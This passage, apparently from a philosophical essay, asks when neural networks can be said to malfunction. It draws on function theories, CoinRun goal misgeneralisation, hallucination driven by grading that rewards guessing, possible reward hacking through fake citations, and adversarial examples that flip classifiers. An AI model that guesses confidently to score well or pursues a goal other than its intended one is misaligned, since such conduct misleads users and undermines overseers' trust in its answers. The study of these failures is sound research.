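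In a network, the weights and offsets take the place of the letters. Each training step changes these parameters from s to s − η∇L, where L is the loss, the gradient ∇L is how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and the learning rate η scales the step. If the loss depends on a single weight w and equals (w − 2)², the gradient is 2(w − 2). With η = 0.1, a step moves the weight by 1.6 when it is at 10 but by only 0.02 when it is at 2.1, so values near the optimum last longer than values far from it.

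These changes are far from random, because the gradient directs them towards a lower loss and chance enters mainly through the choice of examples for each step. Arthur accepts this and compares training to animal breeding, where people steer the variation and the usual conditions for selection still hold. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) places the variation earlier, in the random starting weights, and describes training as amplifying the patterns that reduce error and diminishing the others.

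Lasting through training is not enough to give weights a function. If a neuron's sum is negative for every input, the ReLU always outputs zero. The neuron's incoming weights then have a gradient of zero, so they last unchanged while contributing nothing. Garson's definition excludes them because their effects did not cause them to last.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies a weight by 0.999, a weight with no effect on the loss falls to 37 per cent of its size after 1,000 steps. A weight stays large because its effects on the loss keep restoring it, so it comes close to being retained for what it does.

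Garson's requirement of a population is harder to meet. Weights don't displace one another, since each stays in the network and only its value changes. Features are better candidates. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied dropped some features because they had too few dimensions, which looked like competition for a common resource. However, the competing features were directions that many weights jointly determine.

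A defender of the traditional theory could also attribute functions to networks using Millikan's distinction between direct functions, which come from selection among copies, and derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers, uses this distinction to explain how a synapse can have a function without reproducing, because evolution gave the brain's mechanism for forming and pruning synapses the function of producing synapses of that kind. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* takes up the same dispute over products of learning. A network might similarly derive its function from the training program. But the program owes its own function to the engineers who wrote it, or who kept using it because it worked, so the network's function would still depend partly on its designers.

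If training does give functions, single weights are unlikely to have them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the weight structure of the whole trained model as encoding the functions that training selected. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, writes of combinations of weights that training preserves because they have the right effects. The six-weight network supports assigning functions to combinations. Rotating all three arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so training cannot have kept a weight at 0.866 because of that value. It kept the angles between the arrows, and no single weight determines an angle.

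The whole network can have a function too, most clearly when engineers train several networks and deploy the best. Those networks are of the same type and compete for a single deployment, as Garson's definition requires.

### What training kept the triangle for

Suppose again that each of the three features is present in one input out of twenty. A network that always outputs zeros has an average loss of 0.15, and the triangle lowers this by about 0.146. Inputs with a single feature account for about 93 per cent of the reduction. Pairs account for the other 7 per cent, because two readouts of 0.5 are closer to the correct values than two zeros, which reduces the loss on a pair from 2 to 0.5. Inputs with all three features contribute nothing.

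Training therefore kept the triangle mainly for reporting single features and, to a small degree, for its half-strength readouts on pairs. It cannot have kept the triangle for lifting both members of a pair above the cut-off of 0.6, because the triangle never did that. On the selected-effects account, the network does not malfunction when it misses A and B together. It would malfunction if a memory error later shortened the arrow for A to (0.7, 0), because the readout for A alone would fall to 0.49, below the cut-off.

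Reporting pairs is not a selected effect of a network that never reported them, even though the loss penalised every missed pair. A selected effect has to explain why something is still there, and an effect that never occurred cannot explain that. A network judged only by its own training history can therefore lose a function it once performed, but it cannot malfunction by never having learned one.

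### Davies's argument against selected malfunctions

Davies (2000) argued in *Malfunctions* that the selected-effects theory cannot account for malfunction. Its standards apply to types, such as hearts, and selection favours only those members of a type that have the useful property. If the type includes only things with that property, a heart that cannot pump is not a member, so the standard for hearts does not apply to it. If the type includes every variant, useful or not, the theory assigns the function to variants that selection never favoured.

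The first half of the argument proves less than Davies wanted. A defender can require only that a heart had the useful property to begin with. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed still belongs to the type, and so does a network that worked until something corrupted its weights.

Hearts malformed from birth need a different answer. The defender can define a heart as something that descends from hearts that pumped and has a structure reasonably close to theirs. A heart with a hole in the wall between its two sides meets this definition and malfunctions, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue is not a heart. The required similarity is vague, but many biological categories have vague boundaries.

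This second answer matters for networks because many of their failures are present from the start. One network in the previous section was much less accurate than nine others trained the same way. It never worked well, so it has not lost an ability it once had. It could still count as malfunctioning, even if nobody found a damaged neuron, provided engineers chose its design and training because earlier networks made that way had succeeded. It would then have the right ancestry and nearly the right structure. But if every network of that design had missed the dog in front of the bicycle, there would be no successful ancestor to set the standard.

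### Functions as causal roles

Robert Cummins, a philosopher of psychology, proposed an account of function that does not depend on history. On his account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, illustrates this with the circulatory system. An explanation of how that system works has to mention that the heart pumps blood, but it can leave out the noise the heart makes.

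Researchers can apply this account to a network without knowing its training history. In the six-weight network, the angles between the arrows help to explain both how it reports a feature that occurs alone and how it misses pairs. Both are things the network does, and the causal analysis gives no basis for calling the first a success and the second a failure.

On a purely descriptive account of function, even physical damage doesn't amount to malfunction. Garson considers a kneecap crushed so badly that the knee can no longer extend. On this account, the kneecap has changed and now supports different activities. One could count only the interesting capacities as functions, but then whoever finds them interesting sets the standard.

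Tucker keeps the descriptive analysis and adds a norm from outside the system. A system's actual function is what it computes, which depends only on its internal organisation, while its proper function is what it should compute, which depends at least partly on something else, such as evolution, a designer's intentions or the system's role in a larger one. A system miscomputes when it computes a function other than the one it should. Suppose three devices should each output 0 when given two zeros. The first does. The second is broken and outputs a different digit, so it miscomputes. The third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing, so it malfunctions but doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing.

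This also deals with the worn logic gate in Dewhurst's argument. Tucker can agree that the gate now computes OR but still hold that it should compute AND.

A system can miscompute without having a faulty part. Tucker describes a device whose task requires it to distinguish three voltage ranges, but whose designer mistakenly built it to distinguish two. It miscomputes even though it is exactly as the designer made it. The six-weight network is similar, because it has two dimensions for a task that needs three. If its task is to report every feature present, it miscomputes whenever two or more occur together.

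Gualtiero Piccinini, whose theory of computation Tucker modifies, accepts that a designer's intention can give a system the function of computing something only if that system, or at least properly working systems of its kind, can compute it. A designer cannot, for example, give a rock the function of running Minecraft. This condition could block the verdict above, because no arrangement of three equal arrows in a plane gets every combination right, so networks of that kind could not have the function of doing so. However, the condition is easily met if the relevant kind is feature detectors in general, because detectors with three dimensions can get every combination right.

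Tucker invites readers to supply whichever standard account of norms they prefer, and he allows that a device may miscompute by one set of norms and not by another. A sceptic may therefore feel that the outside norm alone determines whether a network has malfunctioned, but the descriptive half still tells an engineer what the network is doing instead of what it should do. An engineer who knows that the network computes "report a feature if it is alone" can predict all eight outputs, and can therefore judge the network again if the norm changes. Knowing only that the network misses A and B would not be enough to predict its output for B and C.

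### Normal performance and its reference class

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher of medicine Christopher Boorse defined the normal function of a part as its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, meaning an age group of one sex of a species. Disease, on his account, is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. A kidney that filters far less blood than is usual for a woman of forty is diseased by this standard, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* groups this account with others that tie a trait's function to its contribution to the goals of a goal-directed system.

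In a network, accuracy or loss can replace survival. A replacement for the species is harder to find, and each candidate leads to a different verdict on the six-weight network.

| Reference class | Typical performance | The six-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Installed copies | Identical to its own | Normal, as every copy must be |
| Retrained networks with two dimensions | Triangles that miss every pair | Normal |
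| Its own earlier checkpoints | Higher loss, before the triangle formed | Better than typical |
| Feature detectors with three dimensions | All eight inputs correct | Below typical |

Retrained networks come closest to Boorse's idea of a reference class, because they share a design without being identical. Suppose twenty retrained classifiers are tested on photographs of a dog in front of a bicycle, and they find the dog in 60 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A classifier that finds the dog in 45 per cent is three standard deviations below the mean and plausibly malfunctions. One that finds it in 58 per cent is normal, even though it misses the dog in the other 42 per cent.

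Whether a network counts as malfunctioning can also depend on the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports that image classifiers retrained from different random starts had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones.

Boorse defines disease in terms of a substandard part, which assumes that parts correspond across individuals. Hearts correspond in this way, but the seventeenth neuron of one network has no automatic counterpart in another, because training from a different random start distributes functions differently across neurons. Engineers can easily compare the performance of whole networks, but they then give up the search for a faulty part that Boorse's account involves.

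Neander objected that a disease could become normal by spreading to everyone. Boorse answered that what is typical depends on a long stretch of a species' history, so an epidemic does not immediately change the standard. This answer applies poorly to networks, because if every classifier of a new design misses the dog, there may be no long history in which classifiers of that design detected it. Earlier checkpoints do provide a short history, which is enough to reveal a decline, as when further training on other images cuts a classifier's success with dogs from 60 to 30 per cent.

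In *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007), Elselijn Kingma questioned how reference classes are chosen. If heavy drinkers formed a reference class, a typical heavy drinker's damaged liver would count as healthy. Boorse regards age and sex as natural divisions and heavy drinking as an unnatural one, but Kingma argued that biological facts alone do not justify the distinction. This is even clearer for networks, because people choose the design, the data and the number of dimensions. Someone who judges a network by typical performance has to name the reference class and defend the choice.

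### Disorder without a lesion

Psychiatrists and philosophers have long argued over whether a mind can malfunction when nothing is wrong with the brain. In *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, and a dysfunction as the failure of a mental mechanism to do what evolution selected it for. For example, a mechanism selected to produce fear in response to danger fails if it produces terror in safe places. The definition does not require a visible lesion.

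In *Mental Disorder, Illness and Biological Disfunction* (1994), David Papineau accepts that mental processes are physical but denies that every mental disorder must be a physical disorder. Defenders of this position often compare the mind to a program with a mistake in it running on sound hardware. This needs care with neural networks, where the learned weights belong to the program and the chip is the hardware. The comparison is useful for distinguishing levels, since each neuron can compute its sum correctly while the network as a whole fails at a task.

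This might happen through learning. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother. If it hatches beside a person, it follows the person. Every neuron involved may have worked normally, but the mechanism presumably evolved to attach the gosling to its mother, and it has not done so. One can call this either a malfunction without a lesion or a healthy mechanism in the wrong surroundings.

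The central claim of *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* is that mistakes are a phenomenon in their own right and not just a kind of malfunction. On that view, the gosling would have made a mistake whether or not anything in it malfunctioned.

In *What Does It Take to Be a Brain Disorder?* (2020), Anneli Jefferson agrees that a mental disorder need not be a brain disorder. She argues that when researchers do find a difference in the brain, it counts as disordered only because it realises a mental dysfunction. Similarly, suppose a particular pattern of activity across 300 neurons appears whenever a classifier misses a dog. The pattern can be called a fault only because the classifier was supposed to find the dog. It explains the failure, but it cannot also serve as independent proof that the network was malfunctioning.

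Critics of psychiatry worry that without an independent sign of damage, people will label any inconvenient trait a disorder. Garson sees the selected-effects theory as a protection against this. Under that theory, whether attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a dysfunction depends on how the relevant traits evolved, not on what society finds convenient. Networks need a comparable protection, because an answer isn't a malfunction just because it annoys a user. But training history provides weaker protection than evolution, since the engineers who chose the data and the loss may also later judge the result.

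### The agent that ran past the coin

These accounts conflict when applied to a 2022 experiment in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right.

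The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ran on to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A more ordinary failure would be an agent forgetting how to jump. Later in 2022, Shah and colleagues reported further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*, including one in a large language model.

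For the selected-effects theory, the agent's record in training is ambiguous, because getting the coin and reaching the end always went together. The causes of its training are clear, however, because only the coin produced a reward, and credit for the reward then passed back to earlier moves. Butlin describes how this works in Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. After each action, the estimate moves towards R + γQ′, where R is the reward just received, Q′ is the estimate for the best next action, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If the coin is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at 10 for the last move before the coin, 9 for the move before it and 8.1 for the one before that. The CoinRun agents learned by a different algorithm, but it also credits early moves with later rewards.

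Training kept the habit of running right because it led to coins, so getting coins is the best candidate for the habit's function. The habit fails at this when the coin is elsewhere, but whether it malfunctions is less clear. Toads snap at small moving things because their ancestors caught flies that way, and a toad that snaps at a pellet may have nothing wrong with it. Likewise, a coin in the middle of a level falls outside the conditions in which running right was rewarded. The agent probably fails at its function because its surroundings have changed, much like the lung under water.

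Butlin himself takes a less lenient view, arguing that supervised learning, which corrects each output separately, gives a classifier functions but no goals. Reinforcement learning can give a whole system a goal, because it favours actions for their later consequences. If the CoinRun agent's goal is reward, then running past the coin violates a standard set by its training, whatever its designers wanted. But an agent that keeps running past the reward is an odd example of something that pursues reward, because its behaviour suggests a different goal from the one its training history suggests.

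A causal-role analysis is based on what the agent does, so it would explain how the agent detects obstacles, times its jumps and reaches the end, without identifying any fault. In Tucker's terms, the agent's actual function is reaching the end, while its proper function, if the designers' wishes determine it, is getting the coin.

Later work on a related agent suggests what such an actual function might look like inside the network. The 2022 study also included an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues found that the network pursued different goals in different contexts. Eleven of its channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places, tracked the position of the cheese. Changing these channels gave the researchers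 partial control over where the agent went. They described the network's representations of its goal as redundant and distributed, which does not fit the idea of a single faulty component.

By the statistical standard, the CoinRun agent was normal among agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level, since these typically ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that this was much less common in agents trained with the coin placed at random in even a few per cent of levels. Among those agents, the original one would perform worse than is typical.

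New training methods have since changed what is typical. Armstrong and colleagues, in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reported a method that got an agent to pursue the coin without any reward information from the new levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), trained agents to minimise their worst-case regret instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If the coin is worth 10 and lies off the agent's path in one level out of 10,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by only 0.001, but the regret in that level is the full 10. They proved that an agent can still misgeneralise when training comes close to the highest average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In their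 experiments with simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

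## Separating malfunction from expected error

A standard for a classifier usually specifies which answer is right for each input and how many wrong answers are acceptable. Suppose a car maker wants its classifier to recognise dogs in photographs and accepts a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. Each missed dog is a failure, but the classifier may still meet the standard. A classifier with a true failure rate of 2 per cent has an 87 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 photographs. Anyone who treated a single failure as a malfunction would eventually reject every classifier that the car maker considers acceptable.

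Some failures are so serious that the standard allows none. If the same car must never read a red light as green, doing so once breaches the standard.

### Testing a failure rate

Suppose engineers test the classifier on 1,000 photographs drawn at random from the kind it will be used on. They count 31 failures, whereas a failure rate of 2 per cent would produce 20 on average. The classifier may fail more often than the standard allows, or the engineers may have drawn an unlucky sample.

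If the true rate is 2 per cent and the failures are independent, the count varies between batches with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The probability of 31 or more failures is about 0.01. The result is fairly strong evidence that the classifier doesn't meet its standard, but it doesn't mean the classifier has only a 1 per cent chance of meeting it. That chance also depends on how likely the classifier was to meet the standard before the test.

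The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If twelve of them come from successive video frames of the same dog, they are closer to one failure than to twelve, and the calculation overstates the evidence.

### Groups chosen after the test

Looking through the failures, the engineers notice that many of the photographs are dark.

| Photographs | Number | Failures expected at 2% | Failures found | Failure rate |
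|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 2 | 12 | 12% |
| All others | 900 | 18 | 19 | 2.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 31 | 3.1% |

The excess seems to come almost entirely from the night photographs, but the engineers had not planned to examine those and could equally have sorted the photographs by weather, season, camera or breed of dog. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 per cent everywhere and they look at 50 unrelated groups of 100 photographs. A group chosen in advance has only a 1.5 per cent chance of containing six or more failures, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 54 per cent. Six failures in a group found by searching would therefore be weak evidence of a higher failure rate there.

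Twelve failures are much harder to explain by searching. At a true rate of 2 per cent, the probability of so many in a given group of 100 is about one in a million, so even a search through a thousand groups would rarely find one. The engineers still need a fresh test, because they may have settled on "night" after trying "dusk" and "poorly lit", and they can't correct for groupings they didn't count. Searching also favours groups whose failure rate was high by chance, so 12 per cent probably overstates the true rate. The engineers could collect 300 new night photographs and decide beforehand that 12 or more failures would count against the classifier. If the true night rate is 2 per cent, the probability of that result is about 0.02.

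Whether a high failure rate at night breaches the standard depends on how the car maker worded the standard. It would breach a limit of 2 per cent in every lighting condition, but might not breach a limit of 2 per cent overall if night driving is rare and the classifier does well enough by day. With the rates in the table, the same weights would produce a failure rate of 7 per cent in a car driven at night half the time.

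### Errors that no classifier could avoid

Some errors remain however good the classifier is, because the input doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a certain kind of dark, blurred shape is a dog in 70 per cent of cases and a fox in the other 30. A classifier that sees only the photograph does best by always answering "dog", and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

The best guess for an input x is the label y with the highest probability P(y | x), and this guess is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). The average of this probability over all inputs is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. If 5 per cent of the photographs show such shapes and the rest are clear, the Bayes error is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 per cent, which leaves the car maker's classifier only half a percentage point for avoidable mistakes. If 10 per cent show them, the Bayes error is 3 per cent and no classifier can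 meet the 2 per cent limit. It would be odd to say that every possible classifier malfunctions, so it makes more sense to criticise the specification or the camera, since an infrared camera might make dogs and foxes easier to distinguish and so lower the Bayes error.

The Bayes error therefore depends on the classifier's input. In the six-weight network, the input specifies exactly which features are present, so the Bayes error is zero and every missed pair is avoidable. But a later layer that receives only the two stored numbers cannot distinguish all three features being present from none being present, so some of its error is irreducible.

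Engineers seldom know the Bayes error, because calculating it requires the true probabilities. But it cannot exceed the error rate of any existing classifier on the same inputs. If one classifier fails on 3 per cent of photographs and another fails on 1 per cent, at least 2 percentage points of the first one's error rate were avoidable.

### Why language models make things up

A classifier could avoid even irreducible errors if it were allowed to give no answer. This option is central to a dispute about language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word and sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, argued that ordinary training and grading are enough to explain hallucinations. They published a revised version in *Nature* the following year.

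Their first argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. They compare generating valid responses with the easier task of sorting valid responses from invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one accepts each response to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

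Here err is the share of the model's own responses that are wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items it misclassifies when half are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous responses, and the model accepts a response if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. δ compares the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts with the total the training distribution gives them.

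Suppose a model answers questions about birthdays, and for one person in five the birthday never appeared in its training data. It gives the right date for everyone else. For the missing birthdays, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. In the sorting task, it therefore rejects every date for these people, including the right one, and is wrong on half the items about them, or 10 per cent of all items. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or about 0.197, just below the model's actual error rate of 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

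If the model instead answers "I don't know" whenever a birthday is missing, it makes no errors, but it puts a fifth of its probability on a response that the training distribution doesn't contain. This raises δ to 0.2, and the bound drops below zero. Pretraining tends to move a model away from this behaviour, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Under the theorem, a language model can therefore avoid hallucination, but only by matching its training text less well.

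For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem behind this estimate subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grow, so the minimum error rate it guarantees in this example is only about 8 per cent with a million training examples and about 18 per cent with a hundred million.

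*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations with very simple language models. The hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent as the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but made the models fit their training distribution less well, which is the trade-off that the theorem describes.

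A model can also err because no setting of its parameters would let it do the task well. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for each. If it gives "her mind" a probability of q and "his mind" the rest, its error rate averaged over the two prompts is ½(1 − q) + ½q, which is one half whatever q is. As with the six-weight network, inspecting the parameters one by one would reveal nothing to repair.

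### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train a language model further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame its persistence on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining.

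One proposal is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. With ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

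Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as an unintended outcome of training and grading. A pretrained model that invents a missing birthday is behaving as expected if the standard is matching the training text, and so is a finished model if the standard is its benchmark score. But they also note that OpenAI's published specification ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. By that ranking, an invented birthday is an avoidable failure, because the model could have abstained. A company that ranks answers this way but selects models by accuracy is using conflicting standards.

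The ranking does not show whether the model malfunctions, because it does not include a tolerated error rate. Repeating the calculation for the 31 failures requires first deciding what rate of invented birthdays to tolerate.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, causes hallucination. They say a transformer only continues patterns of words and cannot detect when it has no facts to draw on, so no change in grading could remove hallucination. As evidence, they report that an external program prevented every false answer in their tests by checking each claim against a structured body of facts and blocking those that failed. That result shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out other remedies. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research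 in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were right, which counts against the claim that transformers carry no usable information about their own reliability. The two sides disagree about the remedy, but neither thinks that anything in the model has broken.

Much of the apparent conflict between *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) and Kalai and colleagues comes from the paper's definition of hallucination. Under that definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives at least one input an output other than the single correct one. One wrong answer among billions is enough, and so is one "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates by their definition, but it does by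 the 2024 one. Even if some wrong output is inevitable, a model's rate of wrong outputs could still be above or below a limit of 2 per cent.

A more practical complaint is that the theory doesn't separate two causes of error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of ability and a reward for guessing, but do not measure them separately. Anyone repairing a model needs to know which cause is at work, because better grading cannot give the model a fact it lacks.

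Stating the penalty may not be enough either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave twelve versions of four small open models the kind of instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which cannot happen if a model applies the rule consistently. Larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, yet with a penalty of three points all four would have scored better by never answering. A test that only counted abstentions would have passed many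 of Moon's models even though they largely ignored the threshold.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. Xing, an academic writing in *The Conversation*, adds that users want confident answers to any question and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing power. If he is right about users, their requirements may favour guessing too, and hallucination would not automatically count as a malfunction when judged by what users want.

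### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. For example, the network may label an altered photograph a cat when it still plainly shows a dog. The network may be using real information in a way that people cannot see, so the error may not be a malfunction.

Suppose each photograph has 10,000 pixels. In photographs of dogs, each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than mid-grey, and in photographs of cats it is 0.02 units darker. The pixels also vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling dogs from cats. But a classifier that adds up all the pixels gets an average total of +200 for dogs and −200 for cats, with a standard deviation of 100. It labels a photograph a dog if the total is positive, and is right 97.7 per cent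 of the time. The remaining 2.3 per cent is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on these data.

Someone now darkens every pixel of the dog photographs by 0.04 units. The change is a twenty-fifth of a pixel's normal variation, too small to notice, but it moves the average total from +200 to −200. The classifier then labels 97.7 per cent of the dogs as cats. It has no faulty part and still applies the rule that made it accurate before.

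*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines non-robust features as patterns that predict the label well but that small changes destroy and people cannot make sense of. To test whether real networks use them, the researchers altered images until a classifier gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. A person looking at the training set would see, for example, dogs labelled as cats. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about cats.

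If so, the network meets a standard of accuracy on ordinary images and fails only a standard that also requires it to ignore changes people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a mismatch between the human idea of robustness and the geometry of the data. A car maker can still include robustness in its standard, and probably should, but it may then have to accept lower accuracy on ordinary images. In the pixel example, a classifier that ignored the faint brightness pattern would have no other information to use.

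In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Buckner doubted that a feature's usefulness for prediction settles what it is. Some predictive features may be real properties of objects that only a machine can detect, while others may be artefacts of the way the network processes images. He compares these artefacts to lens flares, the bright spots that appear when strong light scatters inside a camera. A flare helps to predict where the sun is, but the scene has no bright object where the flare appears, and the camera that produced it isn't broken.

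On this view, we cannot judge an adversarial output until we know which kind of feature produced it. The network may have responded to a real property of cats that people cannot see, in which case it has arguably found some evidence of a cat, even if the picture shows a dog. It may instead have responded to an artefact of its own processing and treated it as a property of the animal. Astronomers can allow for lens flares because they understand how lenses produce them, and Buckner called for a similar theory of artefacts in deep learning.

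*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If this is right, these features are less alien than either Ilyas and colleagues or Buckner supposed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which non-robust features are as useful as natural ones only if networks can learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that non-robust features are not real features in this sense.

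*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which don't use such features and appear to be blind spots of one set of weights. The second kind is more plausibly a malfunction. Engineers could look for it by retraining the network several times from different random starts. If an altered photograph of a dog fools all the retrained networks, the cause is probably in the data or the design. If it fools only the original, the original does worse on that photograph than networks of its kind typically do. But the engineers would need many such photographs before concluding that the original was worse overall, because the others may each have blind spots too.

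### Passing the test

Retraining also reveals a problem with networks that pass. The retrained image classifiers that differed mainly on distorted images are an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Many different networks are equally acceptable given the training data and the usual test, so an arbitrary factor, such as the random starting weights, determines which one training produces.

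Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 photographs and each fails on 20, which is exactly the 2 per cent that the car maker allows. One fails mainly in snow and the other mainly against busy backgrounds. If they have no failures in common, they disagree on 40 photographs. This disagreement between equally accurate models on particular inputs is called predictive multiplicity, and it matters most when the models make decisions about people. Two loan models may each judge 90 per cent of applicants correctly and still disagree about as many as 20 per cent. If the bank's model wrongly refuses an applicant, that failure doesn't show that the bank picked the worse model.

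A test can also miss a weakness if it includes too few relevant cases. Suppose the classifier's true failure rate is 12 per cent on night photographs and 2 per cent on others, but only ten of the engineers' 1,000 photographs were taken at night. They would expect about 21 failures in all, which is unremarkable, and would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing no night failures. The coin-chasing agents were an extreme case, because a test with the coin always at the end of the level could not have shown how they behaved when it was elsewhere.

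A larger test of the same kind would not have helped with the agents, and it would be a slow way to find the problem with night photographs. Someone has to list the conditions that matter, and the engineers need to test each one separately with enough inputs. If the car maker's specification didn't cover night driving, a classifier that passed its test but misses dogs after dark may still meet the specification. The fault would then be in the specification itself, which is a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 describes.

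## Testing whether any component is responsible

Suppose engineers have established that their classifier breaches its standard by missing too many dogs in front of bicycles, and they want to know whether some part of it is responsible. In a car, they could swap parts one at a time until the problem stopped. The nearest equivalent for a network is ablation, which means switching off a component, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and seeing what changes. Large networks have too many components to test in every combination, so researchers also use gradients to identify components that may be responsible, and formulas to divide responsibility among them.

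### Filters with steep gradients

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used gradients to look for the parameters responsible for individual mistakes in image classifiers built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image to detect a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur.

For each image, the researchers calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter, ignored the sign and averaged the results within each filter. Some filters, mostly in early layers, have large gradients for almost every image. To correct for this, they subtracted each filter's mean over a set of held-out images and divided by its standard deviation. They called the result the filter's saliency.

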